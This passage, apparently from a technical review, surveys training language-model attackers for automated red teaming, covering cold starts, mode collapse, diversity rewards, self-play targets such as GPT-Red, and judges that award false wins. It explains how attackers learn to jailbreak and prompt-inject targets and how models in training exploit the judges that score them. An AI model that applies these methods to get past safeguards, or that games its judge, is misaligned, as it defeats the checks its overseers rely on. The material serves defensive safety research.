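Prakash and Buvanesh found a similar pattern when they varied the task. At first, their model never solved the larger graph, which had ten branches of ten points each. Adding graphs with five branches of five points to the training data let it learn the harder task, with no change to the training method. Graphs with only two branches didn't help, because the model learned to explore two branches and then answer. Graphs with very short branches didn't help either, because the model could solve them by looking up a connection.

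Mixing all the sizes in equal parts also worked, so the developer doesn't have to guess the right difficulty. But the mixture still has to contain examples of a useful difficulty. RL-Hammer also trains on a mixture, and its undefended model was apparently too easy a target to prepare the attacker for a frontier model.

The attacker could train first on easier requests, which the target resists less firmly. This would avoid the need for intermediate models, but an attacker trained to get mildly unwanted replies may learn nothing that works on serious requests. Another way to raise the difficulty gradually is to train the target alongside the attacker, as OpenAI did for GPT-Red.

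Training against a series of targets has its own bias, because the attacker carries forward whatever worked on the earlier ones. It will therefore probably find weaknesses that many models share, but it may miss one that only the final target has. The attacker trained through F2 succeeded against six models it had never trained on, in 22% to 95% of cases within ten attempts. The untrained attacker had almost no success against any of them.

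This makes the trained attacker a useful starting point for testing new models. Further training against one of the six, without a new series of targets, raised the attacker's success rate from 35.5% to 82.3%.

### When success is rare and when it is absent

The extra weight PISmith gives to successful attacks can help only if some attacks succeed. On a simpler benchmark, PISmith's attacker succeeded in 95% of single attempts against the model later used as the well-chosen first target, compared with 11% for ordinary GRPO. On AgentDyn, with frontier models as targets, there were no successful attacks to give extra weight to.

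| Remedy | If success is rare | If success is absent | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded scores and comparisons | Often helps | May help if the scores rank failures sensibly | A higher score without real progress |
| Credit for words and turns | Can help | Needs graded scores that differ | Words that affect the judge, not the target |
| Extra weight for successes | Helps if the attacks stay varied | No effect | Copying lucky or false wins |
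| Dropping uninformative groups | Makes updates larger | Nothing left to train on | Neglect of the hardest tasks |
| Imitating known attacks | Helps | Helps if some of the attacks work | Repeating what people already know |
| Weakened copy | Helps on some targets | May help if the copy is close enough | Attacks that work only on the copy |
| Series of targets | Helps | Strongest evidence | Weaknesses that many models share |

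The entries for graded scores and weakened copies are the least certain for an attacker that never succeeds, because most of the evidence comes from attackers that already succeeded sometimes. Both methods give the attacker something to learn from, but neither guarantees a first real success.

The remedies also work together. In the series of targets, the easier models supplied the first successes and PISmith helped the attacker learn from them. A developer can choose between the remedies by measuring how often the untrained attacker succeeds. If it succeeds even once in a few hundred attempts, giving extra weight to successes and adding more variety to the attacks may be enough. If thousands of attempts all fail, it is better to make further attempts on an easier target.

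## Should the target and the classifier stay fixed during training?

Updating the target during training usually keeps the attacker searching for longer, but it doesn't reliably stop the attacker from settling on a few attacks. Updating the classifier is riskier because the classifier determines what counts as a success. A sensible default is to update the target, keep the classifier fixed, and test the finished attacker against a frozen copy of the target. Most of the evidence for updating the target comes from small models or single training runs. OpenAI ran the largest project but published few of the comparisons that would isolate the effect.

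### How an attacker stalls by succeeding

An attacker that always succeeds gets no more signal than one that always fails. At a success rate of 99%, only 15% of groups of sixteen attempts contain a failure to compare with the successes. Against a fixed target, the attacker also gains nothing by trying something new, because an attack that works will keep working. Its outputs narrow to a few similar texts, which researchers call mode collapse. In an early example, the attacker trained by Perez and colleagues put the word "invisible" in most of its questions.

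The narrowing starts long before the attacker succeeds every time, and it can happen even when the successful attacks work equally well. Suppose an attacker can write only three texts. A and B always succeed, and C always fails. At first the attacker writes A 2% of the time, B 1% and C 97%. Because A appears twice as often as B, training reinforces it twice as strongly, which makes A even more common.

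If each text has its own adjustable score and training follows the exact gradient without a KL penalty, then by the time 99% of attempts succeed, the attacker writes A about 97% of the time and B about 2%. A was twice as common as B at the start and is about fifty times as common at the end, although the two attacks are equally good.

If the target learned to resist A, A's reward would drop below B's, and training would begin to favour B. But by then the attacker would seldom write B. If B had become a million times rarer than A, the attacker would face a cold start caused by its own training.

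### Measuring and rewarding variety

To measure diversity, researchers usually turn each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that another model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Cosine distance is 1 minus this similarity, and the average distance between attacks is a common measure of diversity.

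In 2024, Beutel and colleagues used such a measure to compare ways of training attackers against GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows their jailbreak results, averaged over ten attempts at each goal. Style diversity ignores differences that come only from the goal.

| Method | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning on a moderation score | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
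| The same with a bonus for novelty | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Specific goals and example attacks | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Also rewarding difference from earlier attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Also rewarding difference in style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The last three rows are their own methods. They first had a language model produce many different goals, so that the attacker had to work on varied tasks. They then rewarded each attack for staying close to an example written for its goal. In the last two methods, the attacker also made several attempts in a row at the same goal, and every attempt after the first earned a diversity reward:

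diversity reward = 1 − (highest similarity to any earlier attempt)

The style version removes from each embedding the part that the goals could explain, so two attacks with different goals but the same trick count as similar.

The attacker could have earned this reward just by padding its attacks with irrelevant text, so Beutel and colleagues added a penalty for length. They also multiplied the rewards instead of adding them, which kept the attacker from earning reward for novelty at the expense of success.

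These rewards worked, but a little less well than the scores suggest. The novelty bonus quadrupled the diversity score, yet Beutel and colleagues found that the attacks still looked much alike to a human reader. Their own attackers often optimized for the general moderation score instead of the specific goals. The single-attempt method achieved its goal 15% of the time, and the methods with several attempts only 3%. A higher diversity score therefore doesn't guarantee that the attacks cover more kinds of harm.

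A diversity reward also doesn't correct the judge's errors. An attack that fools the judge in a new way earns reward for both success and novelty, just as an attack that causes a real new failure in the target does.

### A fixed and a moving target compared

Beutel and colleagues kept the target fixed and changed the reward. Two studies that Tava published in November 2026 kept a plain success reward and looked at how diversity changed when the target changed too.

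Both use a measure that compares the attacker with its untrained self. Let d(u) be the average cosine distance between attacks written for the same request after u updates. Then

diversity retention = Σ d(u) / Σ d(0)

where the sums run over the test requests. A value of 1 means that the attacker's spread hasn't changed, and 0.75 means that it has lost a quarter.

In the first study, after every second attacker update, the target learned to refuse attacks that had succeeded. Tava ran this three times, and retention after 24 attacker updates was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Two of the attackers became more varied before narrowing, reaching 1.41 and 1.66 within two updates.

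Some of the final decline comes from longer attacks. Two of the attackers roughly doubled the length of their texts, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, retention rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The mix of strategies also changed, with one family growing from 14% of successful attacks at the start of training to 63% at the end, though in one run it reached only about a third.

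All three runs updated the target, so they couldn't show whether updating it helped. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, therefore added a run with a fixed target and another in which the attacker learned at half the usual rate. The table shows success against the untrained target.

| | Target trained alongside | Fixed target | Target trained alongside, slower attacker |
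|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Retention after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update with retention below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Successful attacks after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Updating the target delayed the narrowing by about six updates but did not prevent it. The gap at update 12 doesn't seem to be due only to the fixed-target attacker being further along. Among checkpoints where 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded, average retention was 0.87 with the moving target and 0.64 with the fixed one, although each average comes from very few checkpoints.

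The size of the gap is less certain. The 0.891 is the highest of Tava's four results for a moving target at that point. The three earlier runs gave 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70, and the average of all four is 0.76, which is still well above 0.496. Tava also has only one run with a fixed target, and its first two updates changed the attacker far more than those in the moving-target run beside it. Both updates happened before the moving target's first update, when the two setups were still identical. Tava acknowledges that these large changes may have started the narrowing early.

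The narrowing seems to come from rewarding only success, which pulls the attacker towards a narrower set of texts at each update. In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole. In the new runs, an attack whose closest predecessor had succeeded was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks. This advantage was about the same whether the target had just changed or stayed fixed.

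Tava's target hardly disrupted the attacker's current strategy. Each update to the target used at most 96 examples and took about 12 small steps. By the end, 57% to 65% of the training attacks succeeded against the latest version of the target. A target that learns faster might keep the attacker varied for longer.

### Hardening the target in rounds

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025; also appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) changes the target more drastically and also resets the attacker. The method works in rounds.

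1. The attacker trains against the target, and a fixed classifier scores the replies. The program saves every attack that succeeds.
2. The target learns to refuse the saved attacks, so they stop earning a reward.
3. The attacker goes back to its starting model, forgets its earlier attempts and begins again.

After about five rounds, the attacks from all the attackers go into one collection. Resetting the attacker in the third step avoids the problem in the three-text example, because a new attacker hasn't yet learned to neglect text B and can find it once the target resists A.

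Yun and colleagues added these rounds to a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a method that already aims for variety. It trains the attacker to match the ideal distribution that Korbak and colleagues derived for the KL penalty, rather than to maximise the reward. In theory, the attacker would then write every kind of successful attack, but in practice it found a few easy kinds and mostly stayed with them.

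To compare the two methods, Yun and colleagues trained one copy of a target on each method's attacks and then tested each copy on the other method's attacks. The target trained on ordinary GFlowNet attacks failed against 31.28% of the new ones, while the target trained on the new attacks failed against only 0.07% of the ordinary ones. The first figure is more useful than the ratio between them, which the paper describes as an improvement of more than 400 times. That ratio means little because the second figure is so close to zero. Updating the target added only 78 minutes to about 22 and a half hours of training.

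The collected attacks also helped protect larger models. After training on attacks found with a 1.5-billion-parameter target, Llama 3.3 70B resisted 99% of the test attacks, compared with 71% after training on ordinary GFlowNet attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, both sets worked equally well. The test attacks came from all the methods compared, including the new one, so the test probably favours the model trained on the new attacks.

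Like Beutel and colleagues, Yun and colleagues found that embeddings can be a misleading measure of variety. Earlier methods scored fairly well on cosine distance even though most of their attacks belonged to a few categories of harm. Yun and colleagues therefore also measured how widely the attacks spread across a safety classifier's categories. By that measure, variety grew each round and levelled off after about five rounds.

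This method doesn't stop an attacker from collapsing. Each attacker may still specialise, and the variety comes from pooling attackers with different specialities. That is enough for a developer who wants a large set of training examples, but not for one who needs a single attacker that can adapt to a new target. The comparison also changes the target and resets the attacker at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each change contributes.

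Training in rounds works only if a fresh attacker can beat the newly hardened target. Fresh attackers did so when the targets had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, but against a much more robust target, the second round might begin with a cold start.

### One model in both roles

In self-play, the attacker and the target learn at the same time. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model for both roles. In each round, the model first acts as the attacker and rewrites a harmful or harmless request, then acts as the target and answers the rewritten request. A fixed classifier, WildGuard, labels the result, and the reward based on the reply's safety is zero-sum between the two roles.

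The harmless requests are essential because without them the target could win every round by refusing everything. The attacker also wins if it tricks the target into refusing a harmless request.

The paper includes a proof that such a game can lead to a safe model. The proof concerns a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. It assumes that a refusal scores 0, an unsafe reply scores below 0, and the target tries to maximise the score while the attacker tries to minimise it.

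1. The target could always refuse and get 0, so its average score at equilibrium can't be below 0.
2. If some request led to a reply that scored below 0, the attacker could do better by always sending that request.
3. At equilibrium the attacker can't do better, so no such request exists.

The guarantee is only as good as the classifier, since "safe" here means that the classifier's score is not negative. It also applies only at equilibrium, and Liu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach it exactly.

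Their experiments compare self-play with an attacker trained alone against a fixed target. The self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse by an embedding measure. When a language model sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics, the attacker trained alone used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacks. The attacker trained alone also strayed from its instructions more often, turning harmless requests into harmful ones or the reverse, so some of its wins were probably false.

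One result shows that a moving target isn't enough by itself to keep attacks varied. The model normally reasons in private before it writes an attack or a reply. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues removed this step, self-play produced the least varied attacks of all, even less varied than those of the attacker trained alone. They suggest that the reasoning helps the attacker find different ways to rewrite a request.

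The target benefited as well. On one set of adversarial requests, a 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful replies 74% of the time before training, 51% after training on a fixed set of attacks and 37% after self-play. (Both kinds of training also included ordinary conversations, to keep the model useful.)

### GPT-Red and its population of targets

OpenAI also trained GPT-Red by self-play, but with separate models and a varied population of targets. The program picks one target for each task. GPT-Red gets no reward if its attack breaks the rules of the scenario. The target earns its reward by resisting the attack and still finishing the user's task, so it can't earn the reward by refusing everything here either.

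The population of targets matters because, in preliminary self-play with a single target, Wallace and colleagues often saw the attacker collapse onto a narrow class of strategies. Adding more targets helped, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack.

Suppose strategy X works 60% of the time on one target and 5% on another, while strategy Y works 5% of the time on the first and 50% on the second. If an attacker faces both targets equally often, always using X succeeds in 32.5% of attempts. Identifying the target and picking the better strategy succeeds in 55%. An attacker trained against only the first target would gain nothing by keeping Y.

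In one experiment, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine frozen targets. Wallace and colleagues then tried the attacks it had found for each target on the other eight, and many failed. The attacker had learned attacks suited to particular models. A mixture of fixed targets can therefore provide some of the variety that people usually hope to get from a target that changes during training.

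Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers on their own, without updating the targets. These attackers did well mainly against the target they had trained on and were more likely to collapse. This agrees with the results of Tava and of Liu, Jiang and colleagues, but the paper reports the finding without data, so it is weaker evidence than a published comparison would be. The data for self-play are clearer. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at beating every version of the target, so the attacker wasn't simply forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones.

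The main purpose of GPT-Red was to make OpenAI's own models more robust. In a controlled experiment, targets became more robust, and did so faster, when they trained against a learning attacker than against a fixed one, even if the fixed attacker could test its drafts. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and reports these results:

- GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 in an internal copy of the 2025 prompt-injection contest.
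- On one hard class of attacks, the share that the model resisted rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.
- GPT-5.6 resisted between about half and 89% of the attacks in sets that OpenAI had kept out of its training.
- It resisted all the attacks that people had written for the 2025 contest, after a correction for one grading error.

These are large gains, but GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and most of the tests. A model that has learned from one attacker may resist that attacker better than it resists others. The contest attacks are more independent because people wrote them, but those people were attacking older models and couldn't adapt to GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-Red.

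### Retraining the classifier

In all these projects the target changed, but whatever decided whether an attack succeeded did not learn during training. Whether a developer can safely update a classifier depends on what the classifier is used for.

When the classifier is the attacker's opponent, updating it is much like updating any other target. Deng and colleagues update their guardrail this way. Liu, Jiang and colleagues describe the method as alternating rounds of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of outputs by making the better one more likely. The guardrail learns from the texts that fooled it, and the attacker must then find new ones.

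The definition of a win doesn't change, because it still comes from the label of the original text. But if the attacker turns an unsafe text into a harmless one, it gets a false win and the guardrail trains on a wrong label. The guardrail's next version would then be more likely to flag harmless texts of that kind.

When the classifier judges whether attacks succeed, updating it can change what counts as harm. Suppose that 10% of attacks really succeed, and that the judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly accepts 10% of failures. The measured success rate is then 18%. If retraining lowers those two rates to 60% and 2%, the measured success rate drops to 7.8%, and the target looks more than twice as safe even though neither it nor the attacker has changed.

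Changing the judge also changes the attacker's training. If the new judge no longer detects some kind of harm, the attacker stops looking for it, and the target stops learning to avoid it. The reward would not reveal this gap. A GAN's discriminator can always be checked against real data, but a harm judge has no such reference unless people keep labelling new replies.

If the judge stays fixed, the attacker can exploit the same mistakes throughout training. *ARES*, by Liang, Ma and colleagues, deals with this by using two models. It repairs the mistakes of the reward model that trains the target, and it keeps a separate judge fixed to decide whether the target's replies are harmful.

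The attacker in ARES doesn't learn as GPT-Red does. It is a prompted language model that builds requests from a list of topics, personas, goals and tactics, and the program picks the combinations that worked before more often. For each request, the attacker also writes a harmful reply and a safe one, which makes it possible to test the reward model directly. There are three kinds of failure:

- the reward model gives a harmful reply a high score, but the target wouldn't have written it;
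- the target writes a harmful reply, and the reward model correctly gives it a low score;
- the target writes a harmful reply, and the reward model gives it a high score.

The last kind is the most dangerous, because further training would encourage the harmful reply. Liang and colleagues therefore retrain the reward model first, then use it to retrain the target. When they repaired both models using 2,000 examples, the target replied safely to 91% of the requests in HarmBench, compared with 86% when they repaired only the target using 3,000. Correcting the reward model thus appears to improve safety more than adding 1,000 examples.

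In the first round, 63.5% of the attacks exposed a failure, compared with 4.3% in the second round, after the repairs. The same judge scored both rounds, so a change in its standards can't explain the drop. Three security researchers also checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with all of the "safe" verdicts and about 96% of the others.

The drop is still weak evidence of how the repaired target would fare against a trained attacker. If every request had a 4.3% chance of success, about 30% of groups of eight attempts would be informative, which is plenty to learn from.

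A developer who wants to improve the judge can likewise keep it fixed during each stage of training and update it between stages. Having the old and new versions score the same set of human-labelled replies helps the developer tell a change in the judge from a change in the target. Success rates from different stages are comparable only if one version of the judge has scored the replies from all of them.

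### Do more robust targets teach better?

In cold-start experiments by Yin, Jin and colleagues, robust frontier models gave the attacker no learning signal. This seems to contradict Wallace and colleagues' expectation that future attackers will learn more from more robust models.

Both can be right, because the reward variance, s(1 − s), depends on the attacker's success rate, s, and not on the target's robustness alone. A more robust target therefore helps an attacker that succeeds too often but hurts one that already succeeds too rarely. If an attacker succeeds 95% of the time, a target that cuts this to 50% raises the variance from about 0.05 to 0.25. If the next target cuts the success rate to 0.1%, the variance falls to about 0.001.

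The two projects were in very different positions.

| | GPT-Red | Cold-start experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker at the start | GPT-5.5, about as good as human contestants | A small model with no successes against the frontier targets |
| Feedback | Can test drafts and see the target's response before submitting | Whether the finished attack worked |
| Targets | Many models, including older and weaker ones | One frontier model, or a weaker model as well |

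GPT-Red's stronger start probably matters most. It had a substantial success rate against every model it trained on, so it always had some successful attacks to learn from.

Testing drafts raises the success rate further. If each draft has a 0.1% chance of working, an attacker that tests 50 independent drafts and submits the best one succeeds about 5% of the time. In an experiment by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker that could revise its draft after each test beat one that made independent attempts with the same number of queries.

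The mixture of targets keeps some signal available when the newest model resists every attack, because the attacker can still learn from older models. Some of what it learns may later work on the new one. But the mixture has to include a model of suitable strength, and the undefended model in the cold-start experiments wasn't suitable.

The same experiments offer some support for OpenAI's expectation. After the attacker had trained on a suitable series of models, a final stage against the most robust one also made the attacker slightly better against the previous model. The extra training alone might explain such a small gain, but the earlier stages had prepared the attacker to learn from the most robust model.

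OpenAI's prediction remains untested, since Wallace and colleagues don't report training a new attacker against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red should still learn from that model. At a success rate of 4%, about 28% of groups of eight attempts would be informative if all tasks were equally hard. If the rate drops to 0.1% with a later model, fewer than 1% of groups would be informative, and most of the learning would have to come from the older models in the mixture.

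## What do the attacker's successes and failures prove?

A rewarded attack is good evidence of a real failure only if the judge's false positives are much rarer than real successes. This condition is harder to meet as targets become more robust, because real successes grow rarer while a fixed judge still makes the same errors. A run with no successes could mean that the target has no weakness, that it has one the attacker rarely hits, or that the attacker never received a signal to learn from.

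### How false wins come to outnumber real ones

The following figures are a new calculation, not a result from a study. Suppose 0.1% of attacks truly succeed, and the judge flags 95% of these but also 1% of the failures. Out of 100,000 attacks, 100 succeed and the judge rewards 95 of them. It also rewards 999 of the 99,900 failures, so 91% of the 1,094 rewards are false. The table repeats the calculation for other success rates.

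| True success rate | Measured success rate | Share of rewards that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4% | 9% |
| 1% | 1.94% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 99% |

The measured rate hardly changes between the last two rows, although the target has become ten times safer. Recognising more of the real successes wouldn't help much, because at a true success rate of 0.1%, a judge that caught every one would still give about 91% of its rewards to failures. For at least half the rewards to go to real successes, the judge would have to flag fewer than about one failure in 1,050.

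Random errors by the judge mostly add noise to training, but an attacker can learn to exploit an error that the judge makes consistently. Suppose the judge wrongly flags every reply that quotes a newspaper crime report as harmful. Attacks that draw such replies always earn a reward, so an attacker that learns to write only these attacks reaches a measured success rate of 100% without any real successes.

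*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) looked at how deeply models in training exploit the judge that scores them, in 12 judge-model pairings. Models exploited the judge less deeply when it had started out better at telling good answers from bad ones (correlation −0.69). With so few pairings, the true correlation could lie anywhere from −0.94 to −0.14. The study also couldn't separate the judge's own skill from its lead over the model it was judging.

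A high score can be a false success even when the judge assesses the reply correctly. When GPT-Red tries to get past a model's refusals, its reward depends on how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. An attack could score well by supplying harmful text itself and asking only for a translation. Wallace and colleagues reject such attacks because the reply gives the user nothing materially new. They also reject attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation with a user.

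### Three requirements for a reward

Liu and colleagues, who train attackers against a bank's guardrails, set three requirements for a reward. It should be informative, distinguishing stronger attacks from weaker ones. It should be valid, reflecting a confirmed failure of the guardrail rather than a fault in the test. It should also have goal integrity, which means that the attacker achieved the goal it was pursuing.

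Most remedies for a missing signal address only the first requirement. Graded scores, for example, can give every group useful-looking differences even if all the high scores are wrong. In the bank's early evaluations, manual checks showed that the rewards overstated the number of confirmed failures. Liu and colleagues write that this can happen when the guardrail is offline, when it lets everything through because one of its components has broken, or when the judge scores a refusal as a success. Their system now gives no reward when the target's reply is empty or the judge's output is unreadable, and leaves those attempts out of training.

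One validity check applies to attacks on a detector of personal information. The attacker has to include a prescribed item, such as a particular name, in a text that the detector then scans. If the attacker leaves the name out, the detector correctly finds nothing, and the attacker should not be rewarded for evading it. A program therefore has to confirm that the name is there, even if the attacker has written it in an unusual form.

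Liu and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on 800 texts from attackers and 1,200 adapted from a public dataset. One method recognises the text in an image of the passage and looks for a match. The others use Opus 4.8, a large language model, or Jev, a commercial model that returns decisions instead of text.

| Method | Attacker texts: name present but missed | Attacker texts: name absent but "found" | Public texts: name present but missed | Public texts: name absent but "found" |
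|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text recognition and matching | 19.0% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Jev | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

Missing a name that is present denies the attacker a reward it has earned, while reporting one that is absent gives it a false win. Even Jev's 2.5% error rate could matter a great deal. For example, an attacker might leave the name out of half its texts and truly evade the detector in 1% of the others. If the detector flags none of the texts without the name, about 72% of the attacker's rewards will be false.

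Goal integrity can fail even when the target has done something wrong. In an example from the paper, the attacker's goal is to obtain a chocolate-cake recipe, but the reply gives someone's email address and phone number instead. The reply is a privacy failure, but the attack did not achieve its goal. If the judge rewards the attack anyway, training reinforces an approach that did not obtain the recipe.

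To see whether this happens in practice, Liu and colleagues collected 274 attacks that Opus had counted as successes, although its explanations suggested that the reply might have broken a different rule. One of the researchers reviewed all 274 and found that none had achieved the goal. Jev rejected 223 of them (81%). Strictness alone doesn't explain this rate, because Jev rejected only about a third of the attacks that Opus had credited in a wider comparison.

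Agreement between judges can easily mislead. Laya, a model with 421 million parameters, agreed with Opus on 52.7% of cases before training on Opus's verdicts and on 92.3% afterwards. Jev agreed on only 80.3%. But Laya may have learned Opus's mistakes too, and Liu and colleagues report no result for it on the 274 false wins. The percentages also seem to come from different mixes of cases, since the published error rates imply that Opus had credited about 57% of the attacks Jev scored but only about 21% of those Laya scored.

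The 274 cases prove that a strong judge can award false wins for the wrong goal. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose cases that looked suspicious. Liu and colleagues haven't tested whether a different judge would produce a better attacker. They warn that the problem could grow, because their system may generate a goal again after that goal has earned undeserved rewards.

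### A classifier without the right category

A judge can also produce false wins because its labels don't fit what the target writes. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained attackers to make GPT-3 state falsehoods. One attacker's reward came from a classifier trained on CREAK, an existing dataset of claims labelled true or false. The classifier was right about three-quarters of the time on CREAK's test claims.

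The attack raised the share of GPT-3's statements that the classifier labeled false from 61% to 95%, but the statements showed no apparent tendency to be false. They were mostly toxic or violent text that made no claim that could be true or false. The classifier had no category for such text, so it had to label these statements either true or false.

Casper and colleagues then trained a classifier on 20,000 statements generated by GPT-3, which contractors had labelled as true by common knowledge (60%), false by common knowledge (22%) or neither (18%). The attacker trained with this classifier raised the share of statements classified as false from 30% to 74%, and it elicited text about American politics that resembled misinformation. When ChatGPT labelled the statements instead of people, the attacker again learned to exploit the classifier without producing falsehoods.

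On held-out statements, the new classifier recognised 90% of the true ones but only 44% of the false ones and 19% of those that were neither. Despite this limited accuracy, it seems to have given a better reward, which suggests that the right categories and relevant training examples can matter more than overall accuracy. However, the 74% comes from the same kind of classifier that provided the reward, and the published examples are often garbled, so the real number of falsehoods is uncertain.

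Casper and colleagues also raise a more basic objection to red teaming with an existing classifier. If the classifier can already recognise the failures, the developer could use it to filter the target's replies. The filter would block the same replies that earn the attacker its reward. The successful attacks can still be useful for training the target, but they can't reveal a kind of harm that the classifier doesn't recognise.

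### Testing with a different measure

To find out whether an attacker has merely learned to exploit the classifier used in its training, a developer can measure its success another way, as Wichers and colleagues did with a separate classifier.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* used different goals and a different measure of success in its final test than in training. In training, a language model judged each reply against a list of criteria written for the goal. The final test used six new goals, such as getting the target to write code that imports nonexistent software packages. The researchers judged these replies with detectors from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. The detectors mostly check for fixed patterns in the reply.

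| Goals and measure | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training goals, scored by a language model | 33.9% | 85% |
| New goals, scored by detectors | 20.9% | 29.4% |

The gain on the new goals is evidence that the attacker learned something general, because it could not have come from exploiting the training judge. But it is only about 8 percentage points, compared with 51. Some of the difference may be due to false wins in the first row, and some to the new goals being harder or less familiar. Scoring the same attacks with both measures would separate these explanations.

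The choice of attacker also depended on the measure. The researchers selected the attacker in the table because it did best according to the language model. Another, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the new goals. For some of those goals, success peaked early in training and then fell, probably because the attacker had begun to specialise in its training goals.

Detectors make mistakes too. They are accurate for the patterns they look for, but they miss other ways of achieving the same goal, and they can count an unusual refusal or a harmless version of the behaviour as a success. For example, one detector for control codes that can interfere with a user's terminal also counts codes that only change the colour of the text.

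On some of the new goals, both the trained and the untrained attacker scored exactly zero. A program had expanded each goal into detailed instructions and, for these goals, had changed the meaning so much that the attacker was aiming at something the detector didn't check for. The zeros were therefore not caused by a robust target or a weak attacker.

### What a success rate of zero means

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The largest success rate still compatible with such a run, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

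1. (1 − p)^n = 0.05
2. n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3
3. For small p, log(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If an attacker makes n attempts and none succeed, its success rate is probably below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 failed attempts, that limit is 0.1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million failed attempts.

The rule assumes that the judge detects every success and that the attempts are independent. If the judge detects only half of the successes, the limit doubles to 6/n. Ten attempts at each of 180 tasks make 1,800 attempts, which would give a limit of about 0.17% if they were independent. But if attempts at the same task nearly always have the same outcome, the data provide little more information than 180 independent attempts would, and the limit is closer to 1.7%.

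More importantly, p is an average over the texts that this particular attacker writes. Suppose a target always fails when someone writes to it in a certain dialect, and the attacker uses that dialect once in ten million texts. The attacker will almost certainly find no failures in 3,000 attempts. The limit of 0.1% will be correct for that attacker but not for a user who writes in the dialect, because the target will fail every time.

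Training changes which texts the attacker writes, so a limit measured before training doesn't apply afterwards. For example, Yin, Jin and colleagues' attacker beat a frontier model only after training on easier targets. A developer should therefore calculate the limit from attempts by one fixed version of the attacker.

### A classifier that rarely failed but was easy to break

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI alignment lab, provided the clearest example of how much the limit depends on who is searching for failures. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a system that reads three sentences of a story and adds another in which nobody gets hurt. A language model proposes sentences, and a classifier rejects any that might describe a new injury. An attacker succeeds by writing an injury that the classifier fails to flag.

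The team made the classifier very cautious. Its first version rejected every sentence it rated more than 0.174% likely to describe an injury, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the system could keep proposing sentences until one passed.

Contractors labelled about 100,000 ordinary examples to measure the classifier's reliability. Of these, 2,447 contained an injury, and the classifier missed two. From this, Ziegler and colleagues estimated that about 0.003% of the sentences in the finished stories would describe an injury. They gave more weight to openings that often lead to injuries, because the system has to try more sentences for those, which gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. An estimate based on two misses is very uncertain, and they warn that the true rate could be substantially higher.

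People trying to fool the classifier found failures far more quickly. They could see its score as they wrote, and took 20 minutes on average to find an injury it missed. With a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, they took 13 minutes.

These results are compatible because the 0.003% was measured on sentences that a language model writes when nobody is trying to cause a failure, while the 13 minutes came from a deliberate search. An attacker that wrote only ordinary sentences would have fooled the classifier about twice in 100,000 attempts, so only about one in 6,000 groups of eight attempts would have contained a success. The attacker would probably have stalled, even though people could fool the same classifier several times an hour.

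Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model as the attacker. Their main difficulty was that they had no automated way to identify the classifier's errors. They reasoned that a model that could do so reliably would make a better classifier. Instead, they rewarded the attacker for texts on which two classifiers, trained on somewhat different data, strongly disagreed. Often, however, one classifier had flagged a harmless text, which was not the kind of error they wanted. The attacker's texts also lacked variety. Ziegler and colleagues did not study this attempt rigorously, so it is weak evidence against such attackers in general.

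The team then retrained the classifier on examples that had fooled earlier versions. These came from people working with and without the tool, and from a language model that paraphrased earlier examples. The table compares the classifier before and after all the retraining.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
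| Injuries missed in ordinary examples | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Estimated failure rate in finished stories | 0.003% | 0.002% |

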